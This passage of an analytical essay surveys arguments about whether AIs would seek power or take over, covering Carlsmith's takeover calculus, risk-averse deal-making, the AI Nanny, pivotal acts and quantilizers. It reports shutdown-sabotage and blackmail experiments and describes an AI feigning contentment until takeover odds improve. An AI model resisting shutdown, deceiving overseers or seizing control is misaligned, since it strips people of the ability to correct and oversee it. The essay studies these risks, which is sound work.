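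He tests the counting method with a place called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the method can accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, but then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

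This is a serious problem for the theorems, but it doesn't affect the four mechanisms, which don't involve counting states. An AI that wants a car to stay red has a reason to avoid Dreamland, however many sheep are available, because it can't protect the car from there.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he might commit would add many more criminal rearrangements without making him more dangerous. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligent AI with imperfect training could still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

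Whether he is right depends on how closely training controls what an AI comes to value. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave good moral reasons. But in the blackmail experiments described earlier, some models recognized an action as unethical and took it anyway, so a sensible answer in conversation is limited evidence of what a system would do with real power.

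The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent with randomly chosen desires tends to keep its options open, but has no general tendency to acquire resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options, since the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends, then power is trivially useful and the thesis is uninteresting.

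### A partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics. He represents a situation as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it makes available. He considers an expected utility maximizer whose utility function is random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent cares about something. If situation i offers every lottery that situation j does and more, this agent is more likely to choose i. If i extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose i and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

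Survival fits this description fairly well, because a dead agent has only one lottery, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Most real choices don't fit, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. His proof involves two kinds of power that different agents want. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

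| Agent | Utility if it rules one outcome out | Utility if it makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An AI with a bounded goal that many outcomes would satisfy resembles the first agent. It benefits most from being able to prevent the few things that could make it fail, as with the guards and inspections in the red-car case. People might find this kind of power less threatening than unlimited expansion, unless they could themselves make the AI fail.

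The ranking problem matters less if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer can do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that most maximizers would be tempted to seek such power unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. An AI that expects to complete its task anyway has very good prospects, so the risk of a failed attempt might deter it from seeking power.

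He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises only when people want different things and won't defer. An AI that wants one red car and an owner who also wants it red may never conflict, but they will if the owner changes her mind.

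### How agents have behaved on limited tasks

The best-known experiments on shutdown gave AI agents a small job. In 2025, Palisade Research asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down when they requested the next one. In the first round, the instructions explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a later paper by the same group, covered newer models including Grok 4 and GPT-5 and reported sabotage rates of up to 97%. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they required the model to allow shutdown and whether they evoked self-preservation.

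Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, the models they tested stopped resisting.

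Their result is good evidence against a general drive to survive, but premise 3 doesn't depend on such a drive. A model that blocks its shutdown because it thinks it has to finish some sums is behaving like the coffee machine. The fact that one clear sentence could change the behaviour is stronger evidence against the maximizer picture, because an agent that cared only about finishing would have no reason to obey that sentence. Still, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown already seems fairly clear, and some models in Palisade's experiments interfered despite it.

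## When a nearly satisfied AI would not try to take over

An AI with a bounded goal can usually gain something from more power, if only a little extra certainty. Whether it would seek that power depends on the downsides of doing so, and taking over the world usually has some. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) assumes that an AI compares its favourite takeover plan with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover, and breaks the comparison into five factors. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates similar factors with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system.

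| Factor | For an AI | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good its best peaceful option is | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it values the world it would control | How much she wants $10 million if she has to live abroad under a false name |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | How much she minds lying and stealing |
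| Chance of success | How likely it thinks its plan is to work | About 50% |
| Aversion to failure | How bad a failed attempt would be | How much she fears prison |

Whether a nearly satisfied AI would try to take over depends on which takeovers are available to it. It might gladly take control of a flourishing world but have no use for one it had to devastate first. If it needed help from other AIs with different goals, it would also have to share what it gained.

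A nearly satisfied AI may not try to take over if doing so would interrupt something else it values. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Conquering the world to check on the paperclip would mean a month away from home, so they would rather stay and be slightly less sure that the paperclip exists.

### How sure the AI would have to be

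Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and its best peaceful option s. If its chance of success is p, the AI attempts a takeover only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > s, or simply p > s

A nearly satisfied AI, at s = 0.99, would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were better than 99%, whereas a very dissatisfied one, at s = 0.01, would need only a better than 1% chance.

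An AI that is nearly sure to finish its job anyway, like the one with an order for a million paperclips, has little to gain from taking over. Carlsmith points out that taking over the world to check on a single paperclip would look less appealing to an AI if the attempt had even a 1% chance of losing that paperclip. He thinks the silliness of the example shows that Bostrom imagined takeover as having almost no downside for the AI.

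The other two factors fit into the same calculation. If failure is worth f, and the AI's dislike of what it has to do takes i off the value of success, the condition becomes

p > (s − f) / (1 − i − f)

as long as the denominator is positive. An AI with s = 0.5 that regards failure as being as bad as success is good (f = −1) needs a 75% chance instead of 50%. Inhibition matters most to an AI that is already content. With s = 0.99 and i = 0.02, success is worth only 0.98, which is less than peace, so no chance of success is high enough. With s = 0.01, the same scruple raises the threshold from 1% to about 1.02%.

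Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post, thinks peace could be quite attractive even to an AI with alien goals. It could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of paperclips, whereas a war would be expensive and would give everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. Another commenter replied that a takeover need not be violent. AIs might spread an ideology that leads people to submit willingly, or lobby for laws that let their factories ruin the climate. Barnett's argument is stronger against a violent takeover than against these quieter methods, which are less expensive and provoke less resistance.

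### An AI that is almost certain to win

Suppose an AI with s = 0.99 has a 99.9% chance of success. It attempts the takeover, because 0.999 is more than 0.99, even though humans already give it nearly everything it wants and the expected gain is only 0.009.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on situations like this, in which the AI can take over very easily and in many ways. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, its aversion to failure no longer matters. Having many routes also makes its inhibitions less likely to stop it, since an AI that won't lie may find a plan that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. A slight preference for the world it would control is then enough to motivate takeover. A nearly satisfied AI has such a preference by definition, unless it objects to takeover as such.

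He considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if AI abilities rose extremely fast. But many slightly weaker AIs would probably already exist by then, some of them guarding computer systems or watching the new AI for signs of trouble. These weaker AIs would make takeover harder unless they joined in.

Staying peaceful is also valuable to an AI because it keeps open the option of a later takeover attempt. An AI with a 60% chance of success today may hold back only because it expects a 99.9% chance in five years. People watching it would see the same good behaviour as from an AI that was happy with its situation.

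### How a human future might look to the AI

Value fragility also applies to an AI's values, so a future that humans optimize hard for themselves could be nearly worthless to an AI whose values differ slightly from theirs.

Suppose an AI's values are √(ab), as in the earlier budget example, and humans care only about a. Both think a is good, but the humans put all their resources into it, so the AI gets √(10 × 0) = 0. Its s is then about zero, and even a small chance of taking over is worth pursuing. So fragility would make a slightly misaligned AI more likely to attempt a takeover, and would also make the result worse for people. One commenter on Carlsmith's post expects something like this and doubts that people could convincingly promise the AI a share of the future.

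Several things could keep s higher. An AI that cares mostly about finishing its current task or following this week's instructions has little reason to mind what humans do with distant galaxies. Humans might never optimize very hard, or they might disagree enough that the future contains a bit of everything. They could also give the AI something of its own.

How much that last option helps depends on how much the AI values additional resources. If control of all resources is worth 1 and the AI values every unit equally, a 1% share gives it s = 0.01. If its utility is the square root of its share, the same 1% gives it s = 0.1. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants from the first 1% of resources would have s = 0.99, even if it didn't care what humans did with the rest.

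### Training an AI to prefer a sure thing

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) propose that developers train AIs to value each extra dollar or hour of computing time less than the last. Such an AI would have a concave utility function, which would make it risk-averse in resources. It might, for example, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It could still have almost any final goal.

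Their running example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. A hundred dollars gives it a utility of 0.63 and five hundred gives it 0.993, while the entire universe can't give it more than 1. This function also has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the AI's willingness to gamble a given sum doesn't change as it gets richer.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

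0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394, or roughly ten cents a day at a 10% discount rate. With the same beliefs, an AI that valued all resources equally would demand about 98% of the universe. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the price would be about $3.94 million, which might still be a bargain for the labour of a superintelligent system.

The offer can't raise s above the AI's confidence that people will pay. If it thinks people are 95% likely to pay and a takeover is 99% likely to succeed, no sum is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain an AI that powerful. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which would have to worry that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test or was being monitored.

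Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI in the example would cooperate, but an extremely cautious one might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394. Developers therefore have a wide range of suitable levels of risk aversion, but they can still make an AI too risk-averse.

### Does caution about small sums extend to large ones?

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that caution about small bets has extreme consequences for anyone who maximizes expected utility with a concave function. Take an agent that, however rich it is, refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. The next $110 must be worth less to it than the last $100. Because its utility function is concave, the value of an extra dollar has to fall by at least an eleventh for every $210 it gains. Measured at today's value of a dollar, all the wealth it could ever gain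 is therefore worth at most

$210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = $2,310

Losing $2,310 would cost it at least that much, so it would refuse a coin flip between losing $2,310 and gaining the universe.

MacAskill applies this result to AI in an interview that Wiblin (2026) summarizes in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. Language models come out of initial training somewhat risk-averse, because people are. Rabin's theorem implies that even slight risk aversion at small stakes means enormous risk aversion at cosmic stakes, so developers might not have to add much more.

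That inference is sound for an agent that is consistent across all stakes. But Rabin used the theorem to criticize the standard explanation of human caution, which is that people have a concave utility function for wealth. If that were why people refuse small bets, then by the theorem they would also refuse large bets that they in fact accept. A model that learned its caution from people might well have learned their inconsistency too.

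Researchers have begun to test whether an AI trained to be cautious at small stakes stays cautious at astronomical ones, since developers can't afford to train it with real fortunes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* examines this question in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and reports that caution learned from demonstrations of cautious choices carried over only partially to much larger payoffs.

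Dhoot and colleagues tried to give models a cautious character instead. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, including the utility function above in an equivalent form, and put them in the instructions of one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, which was not shown the description, to respond as the first did. The training prompts were open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance, without the menus of numerical gambles used in the main tests. In one test, the model is asked to imagine that it has $70,000 in the bank and to choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses its savings. The risk-averse function favours the first gamble.

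Two Gemma models from Google took on the character almost completely, while two Qwen models took on much less of it on average. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best of twelve trained versions of each Qwen model gave the intended answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. Choosing the best of twelve versions makes the method look better than it is, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious about bets it should have accepted.

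Training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, but it changed their expressed interest in power only modestly. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model families, with at most 31 billion parameters. They leave open whether the preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation. The models were also choosing between imaginary sums of money, not facing a real opportunity to escape.

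### Making deals with AIs

If risk aversion did hold up, developers could pay an AI for help with safety as well as for good behaviour. MacAskill suggests offering an AI a million dollars to demonstrate that it is misaligned, which would let researchers study the problem before building anything more powerful. Developers could also pay an AI to do safety research, even if success would reduce its own chances of rebelling. Suppose the research would lower those chances from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the risk-averse AI in the example would want about $2.

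Payment works best when people can recognize good work, and alignment research is hard to judge. An AI that expects the same money for a subtly flawed plan has no financial reason to produce a sound one. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying later, when people can judge the work better, auditing parts of it in depth, and having a different AI argue against it. All three proposals depend on the AI expecting somebody to catch poor work.

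The AI also has to believe the offer. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, and some of them will probably make fake offers to test it. It also can't sue a company that breaks a promise. Proposed remedies include building a long record of real payments, setting up an independent institution to make them, and reserving a phrase that companies promise never to use deceptively. Small payments help because a company can easily afford them. But a sensible AI would know that a company has less to gain from keeping its word once the AI has helped build its own successor.

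A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised another worry, that cautious AIs would never make the failed takeover attempts that might alert people to the danger. The first attempt would then come from an AI that was almost certain to win. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment for revealing its misalignment gives the same warning without the damage. But if the AI doesn't trust the offer and is too cautious to rebel, people get no warning.

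### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Redwood Research proposes satisfying an AI's existing wants when doing so costs little, so developers wouldn't need to change the AI's attitude to risk. For instance, training might leave an AI wanting high scores from a grader. Developers could then give it nearly the highest possible score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. This would cost them almost nothing. The proposal compares such wants to hunger, which rarely makes people dangerous unless they have to steal to eat.

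To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded

0.99 × its confidence that developers will pay

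With 95% confidence, the threshold is about 94%.

Redwood Research identifies three ways this could fail. The AI might be confident enough to exceed the threshold, it might not believe the developers, or it might also have ambitions that no easily provided reward can satisfy. In the last case, satisfying the AI's more modest wants could give its ambitions more influence over what it does. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for control of the future, then once it has its high scores, most of what remains is the desire for control. It would still have some reason to be careful, because it would lose its scores if someone caught it. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying in real resources partly because an AI could be content with its points and still want unlimited paperclips.

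Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. In two informal trials, the proposal's author showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the plan and offered it a choice between a guaranteed charity donation and a gamble on something it might want more. The model generally denied having hidden preferences of the kind described. It might have had none, or it might have thought that admitting them would look bad, and two conversations aren't enough to tell which.

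A satisfied AI might also stop trying so hard. If it kept debugging after ten failed attempts because it wanted a good score, a guaranteed score could make it give up after three. Redwood Research thinks a little extra training could restore the effort, but warns that the AI might adapt to its rewards, as people do to a pay rise, until the guaranteed score no longer satisfied it.

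## Whether a modest utopia needs a guardian

An AI that doesn't seek power for its own sake might still have to take a great deal of it if its job is to keep everyone safe and prosperous, because somebody has to stop a rival from building an AI that kills them. This need for control comes from the goal itself, so it remains even if developers make the AI lazy, cautious or easy to please. Those traits would remove only a different reason for taking control, an individual AI's drive to make sure of its result. An AI that accepted payment to stay out of the way would be failing at its job.

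In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argues that building only a weak system, as safe as a sponge, would do nothing to stop them.

Suppose five groups each have an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a lethal AI. The chance of getting through 50 years without a release is 0.98^250, or about 0.6%. If four of the groups stop, it rises to only 0.98^50, or about 36%. A guardian is whatever power keeps rivals from overturning a good state of affairs. So it would have to restrain nearly everyone for as long as the danger lasted.

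The argument assumes that one bad AI could ruin a society that has good AIs of its own. Nobody knows whether defence will be easier than attack, but if it is, such a society might survive bad AIs much as countries survive crime, and a guardian would need far less power.

### The AI Nanny

The best-known guardian with limited aims is the AI Nanny. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) as a way to delay the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by machines much smarter than people. He thinks that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more damage with fewer resources, and that people will become less able to keep watch. He doesn't want a permanent ban on new technology. A temporary guardian seems to him much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity.

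Goertzel imagines a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It has access to surveillance systems worldwide and controls robot factories, self-driving cars and a huge number of robots. Its mandate is to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job, and to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must also keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest it has misunderstood its instructions.

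Someone asked Goertzel whether Omohundro's argument about basic drives meant that the AI Nanny would seize power. He replied that the argument applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none. This reply is weak, because an AI told to make coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no rivals. But the question hardly matters here, since keeping control for up to 200 years is part of the Nanny's job.

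The inhibition about majorities is a small part of CEV, because the Nanny has to estimate what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, though not what they would want after long reflection. The inhibition would also give minorities little protection, since a plan that 45% of humanity hated could go ahead.

The handover is awkward too, because the mandate requires a more intelligent successor but doesn't require it to be good. If nobody had learned to build a safe superintelligence after 200 years, the Nanny would have to choose between its deadline and its other instructions. Goertzel suggests that people could launch it again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. The 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.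 The temporary and permanent versions could have the same cameras and robots and differ only in whether they are told to give up control eventually.

Goertzel acknowledges the risks and says the idea irritates him. He imagines people finding a fatal flaw just after they have switched the Nanny on, with no way to undo the mistake, and his only answer is "Oops." Instructing the Nanny to be open-minded might help, but he admits that it could misinterpret that instruction too. He also considers that the developers might secretly make it obey them. He hopes the fear of being captured and tortured for the password would deter them, and that an open, international project would make such tricks less likely.

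One reader of the essay thought the Nanny would come too late, because several human-level AIs would probably appear around the same time and some would be warlike. Another thought that dreams of superhuman patriarchs lend legitimacy to existing oppression. Other researchers have objected that a guardian cleverer than people would be hard to control, and proposed global policing with narrow AI systems instead. That would reduce the danger from the guardian's intelligence but would still create a worldwide surveillance state.

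Goertzel's claim that a Nanny is comparatively easy to build has also become less plausible. He was thinking of AI designs with an explicit list of goals, and he conceded that the job might be harder with a brain-like system whose designers poorly understood how it represented things. The developers of today's language models have a similarly poor understanding of how their models represent things, although the models aren't copies of brains.

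### One decisive step

A guardian might not have to govern for two centuries if it could remove the danger with a single act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black ones are disastrous. Dealing the cards 1% more slowly isn't pivotal, but permanently removing the black aces would be, and so would changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red. Curing cancer, though good, isn't pivotal because the cards would still be dealt.

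One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would have nearly 192 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they wouldn't have to rush. Yudkowsky usually gives a more direct example, in which an AI builds tiny self-replicating machines that destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the act would have to be. He also thinks that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, because if the job were that easy, people could do it now without an AI.

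MIRI's researchers came to prefer this plan to CEV because they expected to have very little time. They thought a few developers might have AGI for between three months and two years before it spread too widely to control, while CEV might require decades of experience with working AGI. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* notes that a single pivotal task might also be simpler to specify. Once the task was done, people could take as long as they liked over the rest.

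In the comments on Arbital's entry about task-directed AI, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a CEV-style sovereign is much harder to build safely than a task-directed AI. He allowed that it might be only 1% harder, which fits his view that most of the work lies in directing an AI at all. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that restricting an AI to tasks helps much. He argued that an AI can't carry out instructions safely unless it can predict what its user would regard as harm, and that if it can, asking a human to make every longer-term decision adds little safety and makes the AI far less useful. Yudkowsky answered that a cautious AI could make somebody a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

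That seems right about burritos. But the whole point of stopping everyone else's AI research is its effect on society, so either the AI or its operators would have to judge that effect. The GPU example is also much less contained than the word "task" suggests. The machines would have to work all over the world, near people, in places where nobody had tested them, and the chips they destroyed might be running hospitals. Yudkowsky himself says it would be needlessly difficult to align an AI for this. A pivotal act may be much shorter to describe than CEV, but it would affect nearly as much of the world.

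### A takeover by an AI with the right goals

Carlsmith has pointed out that the standard argument for AI takeover applies even to an AI whose long-term goals are exactly right. If a perfectly benevolent AI could take over as easily as the nearly satisfied AI described earlier, it too would have a reason to do so, to make the future slightly better. It wouldn't kill or deceive anyone, but it could probably find a legal route to power. Yudkowsky's CEV-style sovereign fits this description.

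An AI could be an exception if it objected to being in charge. It might care enough about fairness, legitimacy or pluralism to prefer a slightly worse future that people had made for themselves. CEV might even lead to this result if people would want it on reflection, although the AI would have to be powerful before it could give the power back. Value fragility therefore helps explain why a takeover would probably be bad, but the standard argument that one would happen doesn't depend on it.

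If a modest utopia and CEV both require a takeover, premise 3 no longer favours the modest one. The comparison then depends on how likely each is to work and how good the result would be. Treating failure as equally bad in both cases and giving it a value of zero, the modest target is the better bet if

P(modest target works) / P(CEV works) > value of CEV's future / value of the modest future

If a modest future is worth half as much as the one CEV would produce, aiming for it is the better bet only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed. That is quite possible if CEV is as hard as its supporters think. But the whole case then depends on premise 2, and one can no longer argue that the modest target is safer because it leaves people in control.

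A pivotal act seems less like a takeover if the AI that performs it is corrigible, because the AI remains under human control, though its operators may have escaped everyone else's. Arbital calls this risk from the operators the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AI. The builders of a sovereign are tempted to use it selfishly mainly while they are building it, but the users of an AI that follows orders are tempted for as long as they use it. Supporters of pivotal acts reply that going straight to CEV takes control of the world's future just as surely, with less time to decide what to do with it. They also expect a universe with far more than enough for everyone, so the operators would gain little by being selfish. That is a hopeful assumption, since people who already have plenty of money and power still seek more.

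### Leaving the protection to people

The protection argument doesn't establish that an AI, or the company that owns it, has to be the guardian. *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects will probably cause it eventually if they continue. But it rejects the conclusion that the first company with a safe AGI should shut the others down by force. The company could instead show skeptical, influential outsiders what its systems can do, and help them regulate the technology. It would probably have something alarming to show them well before it reached AGI.

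An AI company's plan to use force could do damage long before the company acted on it. Competitors would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property or even their safety, and race harder. The company would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those people might not trust one another either. *Pivotal Act Intentions* accepts that humanity should have a way to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but argues that AI developers shouldn't build it.

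*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends spreading the work over several institutions and states, which could proceed piece by piece without alarming everyone. A related complaint, in *Pivotal acts means something specific*, is that the search for one heroic act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and that people mostly make complex systems safer without heroic changes. Defenders of pivotal acts answer that this is a rule of thumb, and that you can't use it to recognize an exception. That is fair, but they still need evidence that this case is an exception.

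Yudkowsky and Soares now hope for an international halt, in which governments would agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people and enforce the ban. A halt has the great advantage that nobody needs to align a superintelligence first. But in 2022, Yudkowsky warned that restraint by the major powers only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. For example, if governments limited everyone to a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous AI requires, and better algorithms halved that requirement every year, the limit would be useless after about ten years. So a halt has to restrict research as well as chips, or keep tightening the limit.

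Goertzel thought that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity. This is a serious objection to a halt by one country, but less so to a treaty. It is also odd coming from a supporter of the Nanny, because he says that installing it would take either unprecedented cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. Governments that could cooperate that much could probably agree on a halt, without putting a new kind of mind in charge of the planet. He could reply with his claim that people will be unable to monitor the technology well enough. That may eventually be true, but counting large computing centres is much easier than supervising all of human life.

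If human institutions do the guarding, an AI can cure a disease without also having to stop rival superintelligences, or run a pleasant city without handling national defence. The monitoring could still become oppressive, especially if it had to last for generations, but people would have a better chance of changing it than of changing the Nanny.

### A future with many powers

Protection could also come from a lasting balance of power, in which many people or AIs keep one another in check. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues against relying on this. As self-improving AGIs spread, it becomes more likely that somebody vicious will order an attack while better people are still hoping for peace. The first groups to control AGI will probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. The argument is strongest if striking first wins. A balance might last much longer,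 as nuclear deterrence has so far, if victims could reliably retaliate or if many AIs could combine against an attacker.

Even a stable balance might not produce a good future. Carlsmith asks whether a future shaped by many agents is any less fragile if none of them has exactly your values. It may not be, because sophisticated agents could gain by bargaining and might end up acting like a single agent with a combined goal. That goal could be just as wrong from your point of view as any one of theirs. Or they might divide the universe and each optimize its own part. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third drawing pins, the result could still contain little that you value.

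Many people still feel that a world of many powers would be safer for what they value. Carlsmith considers several explanations and isn't satisfied with any of them. With more agents, there is a better chance that one shares your values, but an exact match is still improbable. Rivals might prevent one another from optimizing to the extreme, but each would still do the best it could with what it had. Something good might also come from agents "rubbing up against each other", as people do in a lively city, but he can't say why the result should be good by the standards of someone who isn't there.

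The earlier budget example shows one way this could work. The true value was √(ab), and an agent with 10 units of resources that cared only about a produced nothing of value. If half the resources go to a second agent that cares only about b, the result is a = 5 and b = 5, which is the best possible even though neither agent has the right values. Bargaining between them needn't make this result worse, because neither will accept a deal that leaves it with less than it could get alone.

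The example works because each agent happens to want something that matters, and because the two goods are valuable together even when different agents produce them in different places. The value would be zero if the second agent wanted staples, or if a and b had to occur in the same life. A galaxy of happy people who know nothing, next to a galaxy of knowledge with nobody to enjoy it, might have little value. So several powers protect human values best if their goals are partial versions of those values. Human groups, or AIs that learned from people, are more likely to have such goals than AIs with arbitrary goals.

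Fragility would also matter less if the agents cared about one another's wishes. Someone who cares even a little about how things go by your standards may leave you a great deal, provided their own wants are easy to satisfy. They might also value your freedom to run your own part of the world, even if they don't share your idea of what to do with it. Many people now respect others in this way to some degree, but that respect could itself be fragile if long reflection tended to lead people to abandon it.

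## Limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal

An AI that doesn't have to defend the world against rivals could have a small job, such as painting one car pink. A maximizer with that job would still prefer painting the car and keeping it in a guarded garage to just painting it, because it takes even the tiniest improvement. Several designs therefore leave the goal alone and change how the AI chooses between plans. Each offers some guarantee, but always one that depends on the designers getting something else right first.

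### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer only has to choose a plan that it estimates will reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it could choose either the brush or the guarded garage.

The rule also allows an AI to do worse than it easily could. Arbital's *Other-izing* points out that a satisficer with a plan worth 0.98 could follow it 97% of the time and a worthless plan the other 3%, because the expected value, 0.97 × 0.98, is still just above the 0.95 threshold.

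Somebody therefore has to add a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans, and most of the AI's safety would depend on that rule. "Take the first acceptable plan you think of" might work well in a weak system, whose first idea is usually ordinary, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a superintelligent AI.

An AI that settles for "good enough" may also accept extreme gambles if its standard is an expected amount. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes this point, which a smaller example can illustrate. Suppose an AI will settle for an expected nine paperclips. A one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips meets that standard, although it almost certainly produces nothing. An AI whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would reject the gamble, but it is a maximizer with a bounded goal, so it has the usual reasons to check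 its work and guard the result.

### Choosing from what people might do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, adds a more careful rule for choosing actions. The designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a competent person might take and how likely each one is. The AI ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer limited to actions the person might conceivably take.

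Suppose the goal is to reduce deaths from cancer, and a flawed utility function gives full marks for making people die of something else first. A maximizer would take that option. A person would almost never do so, which means that a quantilizer probably wouldn't either. The reason is that

P(quantilizer takes an action) ≤ (1/q) × P(trusted person takes it)

and therefore, for any cost that is never negative,

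expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted person

This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that when people know only that the trusted distribution has low expected harm, no other rule with an equally good guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

If q = 0.01 and the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each action, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. That may be fine for a single action. Over 10,000 independent actions, however, its chance of causing at least one disaster could be as high as

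1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

while the person's would be about 1%.

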